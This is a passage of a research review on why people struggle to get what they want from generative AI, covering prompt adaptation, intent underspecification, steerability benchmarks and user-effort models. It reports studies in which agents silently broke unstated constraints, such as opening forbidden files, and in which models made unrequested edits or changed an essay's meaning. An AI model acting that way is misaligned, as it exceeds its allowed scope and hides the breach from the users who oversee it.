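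*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to people's prompts when the model improves. In December 2023, the experiment randomly assigned 1,893 participants to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting. Each person tried to match one of 15 pictures from stock-image sites and had to submit at least ten prompts. The top fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic payment.

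DALL-E 3 users came closer to the target than DALL-E 2 users, by 0.0164 on a CLIP similarity scale. That is a modest difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out whether the model or the prompts deserved the credit, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts from each group on both models. Let $Q(m, p)$ be the average similarity when model $m$ receives prompts $p$, and let the numbers 2 and 3 stand for the two versions of DALL-E and the prompts that their users wrote. Then

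$$Q(3,3)-Q(2,2)=\underbrace{Q(3,2)-Q(2,2)}_{\text{better model}}+\underbrace{Q(3,3)-Q(3,2)}_{\text{adapted prompts}}.$$

The better model accounted for 0.0084, or 51%, of the gain, and the adapted prompts accounted for the rest. The adapted prompts, which were longer, made no detectable difference with DALL-E 2.

This split divides the gain from an upgrade, whereas Vafa and colleagues divide the loss that remains. An old prompt might work better on DALL-E 3 because the new model can draw things the old one couldn't, which shrinks the producibility gap, or because it follows the same words more faithfully, which shrinks the steerability gap. The replay counts both improvements as the effect of the better model. Since the targets were stock images, nobody knows how close a perfect prompt would have come to them on either model.

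In the third group, GPT-4 rewrote every prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, without participants knowing. The rewriting cut the benefit of the upgrade by 58%. GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target or slightly changed what the person had asked for.

This result is compatible with the finding that blind rewriting achieves half of the human improvement, because the two experiments scored pictures differently. Vafa and colleagues took the best picture from several rewrites, while Jahani and colleagues generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged their scores. Blind changes make results more varied, which raises the best score among several pictures but not the average, which may well fall. A hidden rewriter in a product is therefore more useful to someone who asks for ten pictures and picks one than to someone who asks for a single picture with a definite idea in mind.

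Jahani and colleagues also offer a small model of why people stop short of a perfect match. If $\theta$ is the model's capacity, $s$ the user's skill and $x$ the effort spent on prompts, they suppose that quality is $1-e^{-\theta s x}$ and that each unit of effort costs $k$. A user who weighs quality against effort should stop where one more unit of effort adds exactly $k$, which happens when

$$\theta s\,e^{-\theta s x}=k, \qquad\text{so that quality is}\quad 1-\frac{k}{\theta s}.$$

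The shortfall $k/(\theta s)$ remains even when the user makes no mistakes. Doubling the generative model's capacity halves it, which helps unskilled users most because their shortfall is largest. Consistent with this, people with lower scores gained more from the upgrade in the experiment. The theoretical model also predicts that skilled users gain more from adapting their prompts, but the experiment found no sign of that.

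### From copying a picture to getting a wish

All of these participants had a target in front of them, which made their task easier than Alice's in one respect. Unlike a person with a vague wish, they didn't have to decide what they wanted or remember it, and they could check every result against the original.

In another respect it makes the task harder. The reward $-d(x_g, x)$ penalises every visible difference, but Alice wouldn't care whether there are two clouds or three above her street. Most wishes are satisfied by many pictures, and some users are happy to be surprised. The 60% figure therefore shows how people fare when they want something completely specific, not how often everyday requests end in disappointment.

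How much people obtain also depends on their motivation. Vafa and colleagues paid participants for their time and stopped them after five attempts. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts* (2025), which is also about recreating images by refining prompts, says that users usually continue until the result is right or they give up. Someone who badly wants a picture may try 50 times, while someone making a birthday card may stop after the first try.

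The other obvious weakness is the age of the models, which date from 2022 to 2024. Nobody seems to have published a repetition of the benchmark with the image models of late 2026. Some of the results would probably be better today. The older systems made a new picture for each prompt, so a participant who corrected the windows could lose a roof that had been right. Jahani and colleagues told their participants that the model remembered nothing from one attempt to the next. An editor that changes only what the user mentions preserves earlier progress, which should raise the proportion of people whose fifth picture is better than their first.

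More recent studies suggest that people still have difficulty describing the target. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) had 76 people describe photographs for an image model over 456 rounds. An assistant asked them questions before the model generated a single picture. Participants could look at the photograph for as long as they liked, and half of their first prompts were at least 74 words long, but they still left out enough that an assistant with better questions brought the final picture measurably closer to the photograph. This experiment also mixes the two gaps because the targets were photographs, and it did not let people correct a picture after seeing it.

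*OnomaCompass* (2026) provides some interview evidence on chat-based editing, from people who used Google's Nano Banana to create textures. They found it controllable when they could clearly describe the texture they wanted, but finding the words was their main difficulty. One participant complained that the conversation became "one storyline" that continued step by step from the first attempt. Starting each edit from the previous picture preserves what is right about that picture, but it may also make it harder to move away from a poor first attempt.

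Repeating the image study with current tools would require a new rule against uploading the goal image. Otherwise, participants could upload it as a reference and ask for a copy, just as participants in the headline study could have typed the goal if the rules had allowed it. The rule would be artificial for a designer with a folder of reference pictures, but it would suit Alice, who has only a memory of the image she wants and so has nothing to upload.

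## Why is it hard to say what one wants?

Vafa and colleagues' participants struggled even with the goal picture in front of them. Alice also has to work out what to ask for. In Norman's account of how people use machines, a person sets a goal, forms an intention and then chooses actions to carry it out. Designers of conventional software could mostly take the intention for granted, since someone who clicks the "bold" button evidently wants bold text. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that language models remove much of the work of choosing actions but leave the user to form the intention. Their "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between what a person initially has in mind and a prompt that would get a good result.

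### One request, three gaps

The gulf is not knowing what the task should be, how to instruct the model, and what output to expect. One example is a request to rewrite an appliance's installation instructions for a five-year-old. Suppose a father types this and attaches the manual for a new dishwasher.

A man who asks a model to rewrite dishwasher installation instructions for a five-year-old may not yet have decided what the new text is for. A child that age shouldn't connect a dishwasher to the mains, but his daughter might want to understand what the adults are doing, or to help by passing tools and counting screws. He might also want the instructions for himself, in very simple language. Each purpose calls for a different text.

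Suppose he decides that she will help. He has to tell the model which steps to keep and what to do with the warning about electric shock. The model might respond to "keep it simple" by removing the warning, and to "include all the safety information" by bringing back words she doesn't know. He could probably do the rewriting himself without being able to state the rules he was following. Subramonyam and colleagues compare this to explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. People leave out steps because they rely on doing the task to remind them.

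The model then returns a page about a thirsty machine that needs a drink. If the father had written the page himself, he would have a plan for what it should contain. Without that plan, he may not notice that the drain hose is missing, and he can't tell whether another prompt would produce something better.

All this is theory, which Subramonyam and colleagues built from cognitive science and an analysis of existing interfaces. Subramonyam and Seifert (2025), in *Envisioning*, presented a cognitive model with the same three gaps at the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference. They based it on protocols of people prompting generative AI. In psychology, a protocol is usually a record of someone working through a task, so this could be the evidence that the earlier paper lacks. However, their published abstract is a single paragraph and doesn't report who took part, what they did or where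 they got stuck. (It also swaps two of the names. Not knowing what the task should be was the "capability gap" in 2024 and became the "intentionality gap" in 2025.)

An earlier study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023), examined how people who were not AI experts designed prompts. According to *Conversations in Space* (2026), the participants wrote prompts opportunistically, struggled to state their goals precisely and had no systematic way to evaluate the outputs. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that brittle phrasing was a core barrier in that study, since success depended on finding the right words.

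### What prompts leave out

Phrasing seems to matter less now, at least in programming. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models the same programming tasks, varying the style of the request and the information in it. Style made only small differences. Stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by 8 percentage points on bug fixes, and explaining the motivation raised it by up to 7 on new features. Including steps to reproduce a bug made no measurable difference.

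The same researchers examined 718 real opening requests to coding agents and found that 88% contained little beyond a statement of the problem. Only 5% included the desired behaviour or the motivation, which are the facts that help most. Some users may have explained more later in the session.

A model has to guess whatever the prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, for example that a travel assistant should mention visas, then left some out of each prompt and checked whether the outputs met them anyway. In 41% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 71% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 23% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warnings about the weather.

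The models in that study are old, and newer ones probably guess better. But a model that guesses well can stop doing so when the company updates it. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text without being asked.

Some wrong guesses are easy to miss. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks and made either the goal, the context or the constraints unclear. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, which a user would notice. When the constraints were unclear, such as which files the agent must not open, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73. The user would receive finished work with no obvious sign that the agent had broken a constraint.

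Asking for several versions doesn't reliably expose the problem either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had models write ten programs for each of a set of short Python exercises with incomplete descriptions. In 50% to 73% of the exercises, all ten programs behaved the same way, so someone comparing them would have no reason to suspect that the description allowed another reading.

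### Agreeing on the outcome, the process and the check

Terry and colleagues identify three things a user and an AI system need to agree on: what the system should produce, how it should produce it, and how the user will check the result. Before writing a to-do app, for example, a coding assistant could briefly specify what it will build, such as an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items. It could then name the libraries and coding style it plans to use. After writing the app, it could run it in a safe environment and include comments in the code so that the user can see whether it works.

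For the dishwasher manual, the assistant could propose a one-page guide for a child helping an adult, with only the steps that involve no electricity or water. With the finished page, it could list each warning in the manual and show where it appears on the page or explain why it was left out. The father would find it much easier to correct these proposals than to write them himself.

Agreeing on the outcome helps users know what to ask for, and agreeing on how to check it helps them judge the result. But a proposal is of limited use if it scrolls out of sight after one exchange. According to *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), systems that infer what a user wants rarely keep that interpretation where the user can inspect and revise it later. Users then have to correct the same misunderstanding in one output after another.

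### How a design drifts

Park and colleagues studied how these repeated corrections affect the design of app screens and web pages. Words such as "trustworthy" have many visual meanings. A trustworthy checkout page could have blue colours, traditional lettering or more white space. Suppose a designer asks for a trustworthy page and gets one with all three. She likes the lettering but finds the page dull, so she asks for something "more modern". She doesn't know that the lettering came from "trustworthy" and hasn't told the model that she likes it, so the new version may well replace it.

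Users may therefore begin each round with a partial understanding of the last output and make a vague request with unpredictable effects. Successive changes gradually pull a design away from its original intent, which Park and colleagues call "semantic drift". They cite earlier research in which designers often gave up after a few attempts and started again.

To remedy this, they kept the user's intent outside the conversation, in a panel with fields for the product's purpose and users, its visual style, the function of each screen and the components. People fill in what they care about and leave the rest to the model. After generating a page, the system analyses it and adds the model's choices to the panel, so the designer would see the lettering listed. When she changes a field, the system sends the generator that change, the existing code and an instruction to preserve everything else.

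Park and colleagues had 14 practitioners use this panel and an ordinary chat, both running on the same generator. Five participants described ripple effects in the chat. One had asked for a change to the top section and found that the buttons at the bottom had changed colour. On a seven-point scale, participants rated ease of modification 3.7 on average for the chat and 6.0 for the panel. Their ratings of how well the result matched their goal differed less, at 4.9 and 5.6. These are opinions from a small group, and nobody independently compared the final pages with what the participants had intended. The panel clearly made editing feel more predictable, but there is weaker evidence that it produced better designs.

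Whether drift is a loss also depends on what the designer wants. The modern page is a failure if she wanted a traditional one all along, but she may have discovered along the way that she prefers the modern one.

### Does the wish exist before the words?

On one account, people already know what they want but have difficulty expressing it. Alice's street fits this account well, since it was a real place and she would recognise it. So do the reproduction tasks, in which people had a definite goal but couldn't write a prompt that achieved it.

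In *Lost in Translation*, Cheng, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) recorded ten designers thinking aloud as they built objects in 3D design software. The software's command history can show that a designer rounded an edge, but not whether they did it for looks, strength or ease of manufacture. The recordings contained reasons and plans that appeared in neither the command history nor the finished shape. The designers could state many of their reasons when asked to talk, but knowing when to use a particular modelling strategy is harder to put into words, because people mostly learn it by practice.

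On the other account, the wish forms while the person looks at outputs. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay with a "unique" tone but can't say what kind when the assistant asks. One draft is too emotional and the next too distant. The user realises only after seeing both drafts that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

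They express this as a rule. Let $I_t$ be the set of things the user knows they want at turn $t$, and let $R(I_t)$ be the more specific wishes that the user would adopt if something brought them up. Then

$$I_{t+1}=I_t\cup\{\,i\in R(I_t): \text{the response at turn } t \text{ asks about } i \text{ or shows it}\,\}.$$

A person who knows only that a poem should include an animal might see a draft about a dog and realise that they want a pet. They can then ask for a pet, but not yet for a tabby cat, because a user can request only what is in $I_t$. An open question like "what type of pet?" therefore gets no useful answer.

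Even people with very exact goals refine them as they use a system. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. The mathematicians ran over 2,300 experiments in three months, revising their problem statements and scoring rules as results came in. Earlier users of the system worked on how many equal spheres can touch a central one, and got better results by requesting a search procedure than by requesting the arrangement itself. Their goal of fitting more spheres never changed, though. They learned how to ask for it, which fits the first account at least as well.

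The accounts make different predictions about longer prompts. If the wish already exists, a longer prompt should help as long as the person has words for the extra details. If the wish hasn't formed yet, a longer first prompt can contain only guesses, and the details the person writes should be more useful after they have seen some outputs. On either account, a longer prompt works less well if the model loses track of the requirements. Yang and colleagues found that models followed single requirements about 99% of the time, but that GPT-4o followed only 85% of them when a prompt contained 19.

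Examples should help people whether or not they already know what they want. Someone who already knows can point to the closest example, and should end up wanting the same thing whichever examples they see. For someone still deciding, even a bad example can reveal a preference, and different examples may lead them to want different things. However, Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people become attached to an early output and make small improvements to it instead of exploring alternatives.

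Kim, Lee and colleagues tested a model trained to offer options when a user seemed unsure. Seventy-five people each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those using the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model. With equal groups of 25, that is a difference of one person. They also found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations. This fits their view that wishes become more specific, but people whose wishes were settled from the start would also rarely reverse them.

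### Could a stronger model infer the rest?

Saying exactly what one wants will matter less as models improve, at least for things most people would want in the same situation and for facts the model can look up. A good human assistant doesn't need every detail, and a model that knows how people talk to children could write a sensible dishwasher guide from one line. If Alice gives her old address, an assistant that can search the web might find photographs of the street.

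However, some of the missing facts exist only in the user's head. Two people can type identical prompts and want different things, and no single output can satisfy both, however capable the model is. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such facts can matter, using 100 programming tasks built from real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it had only the client's initial request and the project files, 49% when it could question a simulated client first, and 75% when it had the full requirements.

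The 6% probably exaggerates the problem, because the tests required particular input and output formats that a real client might not care about. The researchers also did not run their strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, without access to the client, so it is unclear how greater capability affects guessing. But the client decides which cancellations qualify for a refund, and a stronger model can only guess that rule unless the client has left evidence of it somewhere.

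The simulated client also had complete requirements from the start, which many real clients don't. If a real client hasn't yet decided who should get a refund, there is no answer for the model to infer. The model can propose a rule, and the client may find out what they want by objecting to it.

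## Does the model follow a clear request?

Suppose Alice is certain that her side of the street had twelve houses. She can easily say this in a prompt, and anyone can check the picture by counting. If it shows nine houses, the problem lies with the model. The reproduction tasks gave signs of such failures, since judges often found that a prompt described the goal better than the picture the model made from it. Researchers can measure these failures more directly by asking for something a program can score, such as the number of objects in a picture or the formality of a text.

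### Reaching a value and getting it on request

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, apply control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to steer machines, to conversations with a model. A conversation starts in a state $x_0$, the opening text. At each turn the user supplies an input $u_t$, and the model's reply becomes the next state. A scoring program $h$ then measures the property of interest:

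$$x_t=\phi(x_{t-1},\dots,x_0;\,u_{t-1},\dots,u_0),\qquad y_t=h(x_t).$$

Here $\phi$ is the model, whose reply depends on the whole conversation so far, and $y_t$ is the measured value, such as a formality score.

The reachable set of an opening contains every value of $y$ that some series of inputs can produce from it in a given number of turns. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening. For example, if a conversation that opens with "Hi" can produce sentences of 3, 5 or 8 words, and one that opens with "Hello" can produce sentences of 2, 3 or 5 words, the controllable set is 3 and 5. In practice, Cheng and colleagues require a value to be reachable from only 90% of openings. They also allow a margin of error on continuous scales, such as 0.1 for a formality score between 0 and 1.

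A model can produce every value of a property and still not produce the one requested. Calibration, meaning how closely the value obtained matches the value requested, must therefore be measured separately. Cheng and colleagues report the average size of the error and the correlation between the requested and obtained values.

### How many samples does a test need?

Nobody can try every possible conversation, so the reachable set has to be estimated from a sample. Divide the range of $y$ into $N$ bins, and ignore any bin that a random conversation lands in with probability below $p$. One conversation misses a given remaining bin with probability at most $1-p$, and $m$ independent conversations all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. Since there are at most $N$ such bins, the chance of missing at least one is no more than $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, and to have at least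 one sample per bin, one needs

$$m\;\ge\;\max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

With 10 bins, $\delta=0.05$ and $p=0.05$, the second term is $\log 0.005/\log 0.95\approx 103.3$, so 104 conversations are enough. The formula is conservative because it makes no assumptions about how the model works. When Cheng and colleagues tested it on one small language model, about 40 samples were enough to reach the guaranteed reliability.

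Estimating the controllable set takes many more conversations because the test has to cover many openings. If slightly fewer than 90% of openings can reach a value, there is less than a 0.2% chance that 60 random openings can all reach it. With the experiments' settings and ten bins, the formulas give about 60 openings and roughly 200 conversations from each. Each opening needs that many because the estimates of all 60 reachable sets have to be right at once.

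The guarantee covers only one way of wording requests, one set of openings and one scoring program. If a value never appears, this way of asking rarely or never produces it, but a different prompt might produce it easily. Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that some prompts do produce the extremes of their formality scale. Their negative results are therefore about steering, not about what the models can produce, and anyone who changes the wording or the task has to run the test again.

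### Asking for a text that is 25% formal

The main text experiment prompted three small language models for a story with a given formality, such as 25.65%, and a neural network scored each reply. Each follow-up prompt stated whether the reply was too formal or too informal, repeated the requested number, gave the score, and requested another attempt. None of the models was fully controllable within five turns. When the first prompt also included five example sentences with their formality levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

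"25.65% formal" is precise but has no agreed meaning, so I don't think the result without examples shows that the models disregard clear requests. A human writer would also need to see what the scale looks like, which the examples show. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the scale in one turn with examples than in five turns of feedback without them, but SmolLM3-3B covered more with the five turns of feedback.

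More surprisingly, models given feedback often overshot the target, going from too informal to too formal or the reverse. They had both the target and their last score, so they should have moved closer with each attempt. The two models that did best with examples overshot more visibly. Perhaps they respond to "too informal" by switching to another style when a small adjustment would do.

Feedback worked in some conversations. In one, Qwen3-4B was asked for 25.65% formality and replied with a complaint about being tired of the weather, which scored 12.27%. After one correction, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today" and scored 25.24%. In another, the target was 96.31%, and the model wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once". Told that this was slightly too formal, it changed the ending to "immediately", then to "without delay", and then back to "at once". Every version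 scored between 99.6% and 99.7%, which was close enough to the target to count as a success, but the corrections had no useful effect.

A real user would give different feedback. An editor who finds a sentence too stiff would probably point to "designated location" and suggest "meeting point", showing the model what to change and in which direction. The experiment shows that small models don't reliably follow numerical feedback from a template, but it doesn't show how well they would follow an editor's feedback.

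Success on one task also didn't predict success on another. Qwen3-4B was fully controllable when asked for odd or even numbers, but it reached only 7% of the requested range of average word lengths, from 2 to 10 letters. It often produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". Gemma3-4B reached 61% of that range but was not fully controllable on odd and even numbers. The word-length prompt may have contributed to the failures, because it gives "Stop redistribution!" as an example of an average of ten letters when the average is nine. A current assistant that can run code could count the letters before replying, so this weakness is probably easy to fix.

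### Twelve houses

The prompts asked the image models for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background and covered 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, missed the requested number by 3.52 on average for the median kind of object. A model that always drew ten objects would miss by 5.24 on average, so the number in the prompt clearly had an effect.

Models differ in how well they follow a request like Alice's for twelve houses. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested five open image models and had people count the objects in 3,088 pictures. They generated pictures from the same starting noise with different numbers in the prompt, then checked how often the larger request produced more objects. Leaving out ties, chance would give 50%. For requests between two and eight, the larger request produced more objects in 80% to 99% of pairs. For requests between 12 and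 25, it did so in 78% of pairs for Qwen-Image and 73% for FLUX.2 klein, but only 57% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 47% for FLUX.1-dev. Asking Stable Diffusion for 25 houses instead of twelve would change the number of houses but not reliably increase it.

The usual scores don't show this difference. When asked for 12 to 30 objects, even the best of the five models drew exactly the right number in only 21% of pictures. Average relative error doesn't solve the problem either, because a program that always drew sixteen objects would have an error of 27%, lower than the 38% of a simulated model that loosely follows the requested number.

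Yue and Vance also show that these failures are partly a steering problem, since the model can produce the right number of objects much more often than it does from a prompt alone. When they started Stable Diffusion from a noisy grid containing the requested number of objects, people found the right count in 59% of pictures, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave the number. If Alice can supply a rough sketch with twelve boxes, she may do better than by emphasizing "twelve" in her prompt.

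Commercial systems have trouble with large numbers too. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them with requests for up to 100 objects. The score is roughly one minus the relative error, so an exact count gets 1. With one kind of object per picture, the best system scored below 0.75 for requests up to 25, and none scored above 0.16 for requests over 75. However, OpenAI's pictures were made in early 2025 with DALL-E 3, which the company has since replaced several times. Half the prompts also asked for flaws, such as blurred, merged or cropped objects, which make counting harder.

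Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that objects may compete for space. If a model places $n$ objects independently in $M$ possible positions, about $n(n-1)/2$ pairs could collide, each with probability $1/M$, so the expected loss is roughly

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}.$$

With 100 positions, collisions would remove an average of about half an object out of ten, and about four out of thirty. Coordinated placement avoids collisions, which fits the finding that prompts asking for a grid scored higher than those asking for a scene or a random arrangement. But collisions cannot be the whole explanation, because they cannot account for cases with too many objects.

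Automatic counting adds errors of its own. Wadhwa and colleagues found that relying on any single detector, instead of combining three, shifted the overall score by at least 0.10. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), an automatic counter gave scores 4 to 6 percentage points higher than people did for the same 2,280 images. One detector counted fewer objects in FLUX.2 klein's pictures when the request rose from 12 to 25, although people counted more. The average miss of 3.52 in GenCtrl was also measured with a detector, so some of it may come from miscounting.

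The models in GenCtrl did worse on position than on counting, although position should be easier to check. When asked to put a single object in a corner or the centre of a white background, they tended to put it in the centre. FLUX-s did best and could place the object in all five positions, but it often put it in the wrong one.

In the saturation test, each prompt specified a colour intensity between 0% and 100%. Cheng and colleagues describe saturation as not controllable, which is true in the everyday sense but not quite by their own definition. Two of the models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range of saturations, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so the request had little effect on the result.

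### Changing one thing and nothing else

A request to change one property of a text usually comes with an unspoken request to leave everything else alone. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure both parts. They give each text four coordinates between 0 and 1, for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the target and $\hat z$ the result. The error $z^*-\hat z$ has a part along the requested direction, $e_\parallel$, and a part at right angles to it, $e_\perp$. The two measures are

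$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\lVert e_\parallel\rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert},\qquad \text{side effects}=\frac{\lVert e_\perp\rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}.$$

Suppose a teacher asks a model to make a text 0.4 harder to read without changing its formality. The model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.4=0.25$, because the model delivered three quarters of the requested change. The side-effect score is $0.3/\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}\approx0.71$, because the unwanted change in formality was as large as the change in difficulty.

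When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, tended to make it more formal as well. The two properties often go together in ordinary writing. The model missed the target by a median of 0.535 on requests that went against this association, such as making a text harder to read but less formal, compared with 0.404 on requests that went along with it.

Requests in the main benchmark combined three changes, and the lowest median side-effect score was 0.718. I would not read all of that as unwanted change, because the score also rises when a model makes the requested changes in the wrong proportions, such as making a text much longer but only slightly more formal when the user wanted equal amounts of both. A smaller test with one requested change and two measured properties is easier to interpret. In that test, Llama-3.1-8B had an average side-effect score of only 0.147,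 but mainly because it changed the texts so little. Its miscalibration was 0.986, when leaving every text untouched would give exactly 1, and it copied the original in 13% of cases.

Chang and colleagues then trained this model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for landing close to the target. Miscalibration fell to 0.294, while side effects stayed about the same at 0.160. In one example of a side effect, the trained model was asked to make a news story less formal and added so many filler phrases that the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words. The readability formula uses only the length of sentences and words, so it rated the chatty version almost three school grades harder, though many readers would probably not find it harder to read.

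Formulas like these can also miss changes that matter more to the writer. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku reversed the argument by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and it dropped the "perhaps". The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, some of them about its content, so the instructions partly conflicted.

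Code gives a cleaner test because researchers can know the smallest correct change in advance. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python functions and asked recent models to fix them. Half of the bugs required changing only one token. In one case where changing one line was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including checks that nobody had requested. Both its version and the one-line fix passed the tests.

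On a scale where 1 means replacing the whole function, the models' successful repairs changed an average of 0.195 more than necessary. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request reduced this excess to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. About a third of the excess therefore arose because the user had not stated a preference for small changes. The rest remained even after the user stated it, though some of the larger repairs were valid alternative fixes.

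In the text experiments by Chang and colleagues, telling the model to change nothing else helped only a little. This is probably because it is hard to make a text more formal without replacing words that also affect its difficulty and length, whereas a programmer can change one line of code and leave the rest alone.

### What improves with scale?

Larger models reach more of the values people ask for. Cheng and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The controllable share of the formality scale kept growing up to the largest version. Calibration improved most between the smallest versions and levelled off somewhere between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

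Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. Random scores would miss by 0.33 on average. The model did respond to the request, since its results correlated with the requested formality, but on average it came no closer than a model that always wrote text of medium formality, which would also miss by 0.25. The 4-billion-parameter version with five examples missed by only 0.09. At these sizes, using examples to show the model what the scale means helped far more than adding parameters.

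Side effects depend less on model size. Between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.455, but side effects hardly changed. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the GPT models up to GPT-4.1. In code, larger versions of one open model fixed more bugs, but the excess in their successful repairs rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. More reasoning before the answer didn't reliably help either.

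Differences in training may matter more. The excess for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort was over four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, although both were among the strongest models when Zhu and colleagues tested them. The same researchers trained an open model with reinforcement learning that rewarded small repairs, which cut its excess to 0.050 on kinds of bug it had not seen in training. Companies could probably reduce unwanted edits considerably by training against them, and newer models may already be better.

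Requests that a model either meets or fails are close to solved. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided forbidden words more than 99% of the time, while two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, did so only about 80% of the time. Requests for a certain amount of something are harder. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku to adjust an allocation of resources, using ten words for the size of the change, from "slightly" to "drastically". The ten words produced only five different typical amounts, and four of the milder words produced the same one, so a user who picks a slightly stronger word may get the same result.

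## Why do people accept an output they did not quite want?

Alice may know what is wrong with her picture, be able to describe it and have a model that would follow her instructions, yet still stop because the picture is nearly right and another round takes effort. In the small model by Jahani and colleagues, a user stops when more effort is not worth the improvement, but this does not tell us in which direction the result will differ from what the user wanted. Castro, Gao and Martin (*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, 2023, revised November 2026) propose that someone who says little gets something close to the AI's default, meaning what it produces when the user has expressed no preference, so people who use the same AI compromise in the same direction and their outputs become more alike than their wishes.

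### What it costs to be specific

Suppose people who ask for a brick street want much the same thing but differ in how shabby it should look. Let $\theta$ be a person's preferred shabbiness, scaled so that preferences follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Alice's street is at $\theta=1$, which is shabbier than about 84% of people want.

Castro and colleagues compress the whole exchange, including prompts, follow-ups and manual edits, into one message $s$. It equals $\theta$ plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the user makes the error smaller by spending more effort. The AI knows how tastes vary in the population and how precise the message is. It returns its best guess at $\theta$, which is a weighted average of the message and the population mean:

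$$\hat\theta=(1-v)\,s+v\cdot 0,\qquad v=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The weight on the mean is $v$. A user who says nothing has $v=1$ and gets the default output, 0. Getting $v$ close to 0 takes a very precise message.

The result misses $\theta$ for two reasons. The AI pulls it towards the mean by $v\theta$, and the error in the message shifts it by $(1-v)$ times that error. The average squared miss is therefore $v^2\theta^2+(1-v)^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2=v/(1-v)$, the second term equals $v(1-v)$. The message carries $\tfrac12\ln(1/v)$ units of information (the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits), and each unit costs the user $\lambda$. The user's total loss is

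$$L(v)=v^2\theta^2+v(1-v)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\ln v.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is high for someone who is in a hurry or struggles to describe what they want, and low for an artist who cares about every detail or anyone whose AI has a record of their tastes.

Setting the derivative of $L$ to zero gives $4(\theta^2-1)v^2+2v-\lambda=0$, and the solution that can be a minimum is

$$v=\frac{\lambda}{1+\sqrt{1+4\lambda(\theta^2-1)}}.$$

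This matches the closed form that Castro and colleagues derive, which simplifies to $v=1/(1+\sqrt{4\theta^2-3})$ when $\lambda=1$. The square root has no real value when $\theta$ is closer to the mean than $\sqrt{3/4}\approx0.87$. For those users the loss keeps falling until $v=1$, so they say nothing and take the default. The table shows outcomes for users at different distances from the mean.

| Preference $\theta$ | Bits sent | Average output | Average squared miss | Total loss |
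|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.57 | 0.36 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.56 | 0.32 | 1.28 |

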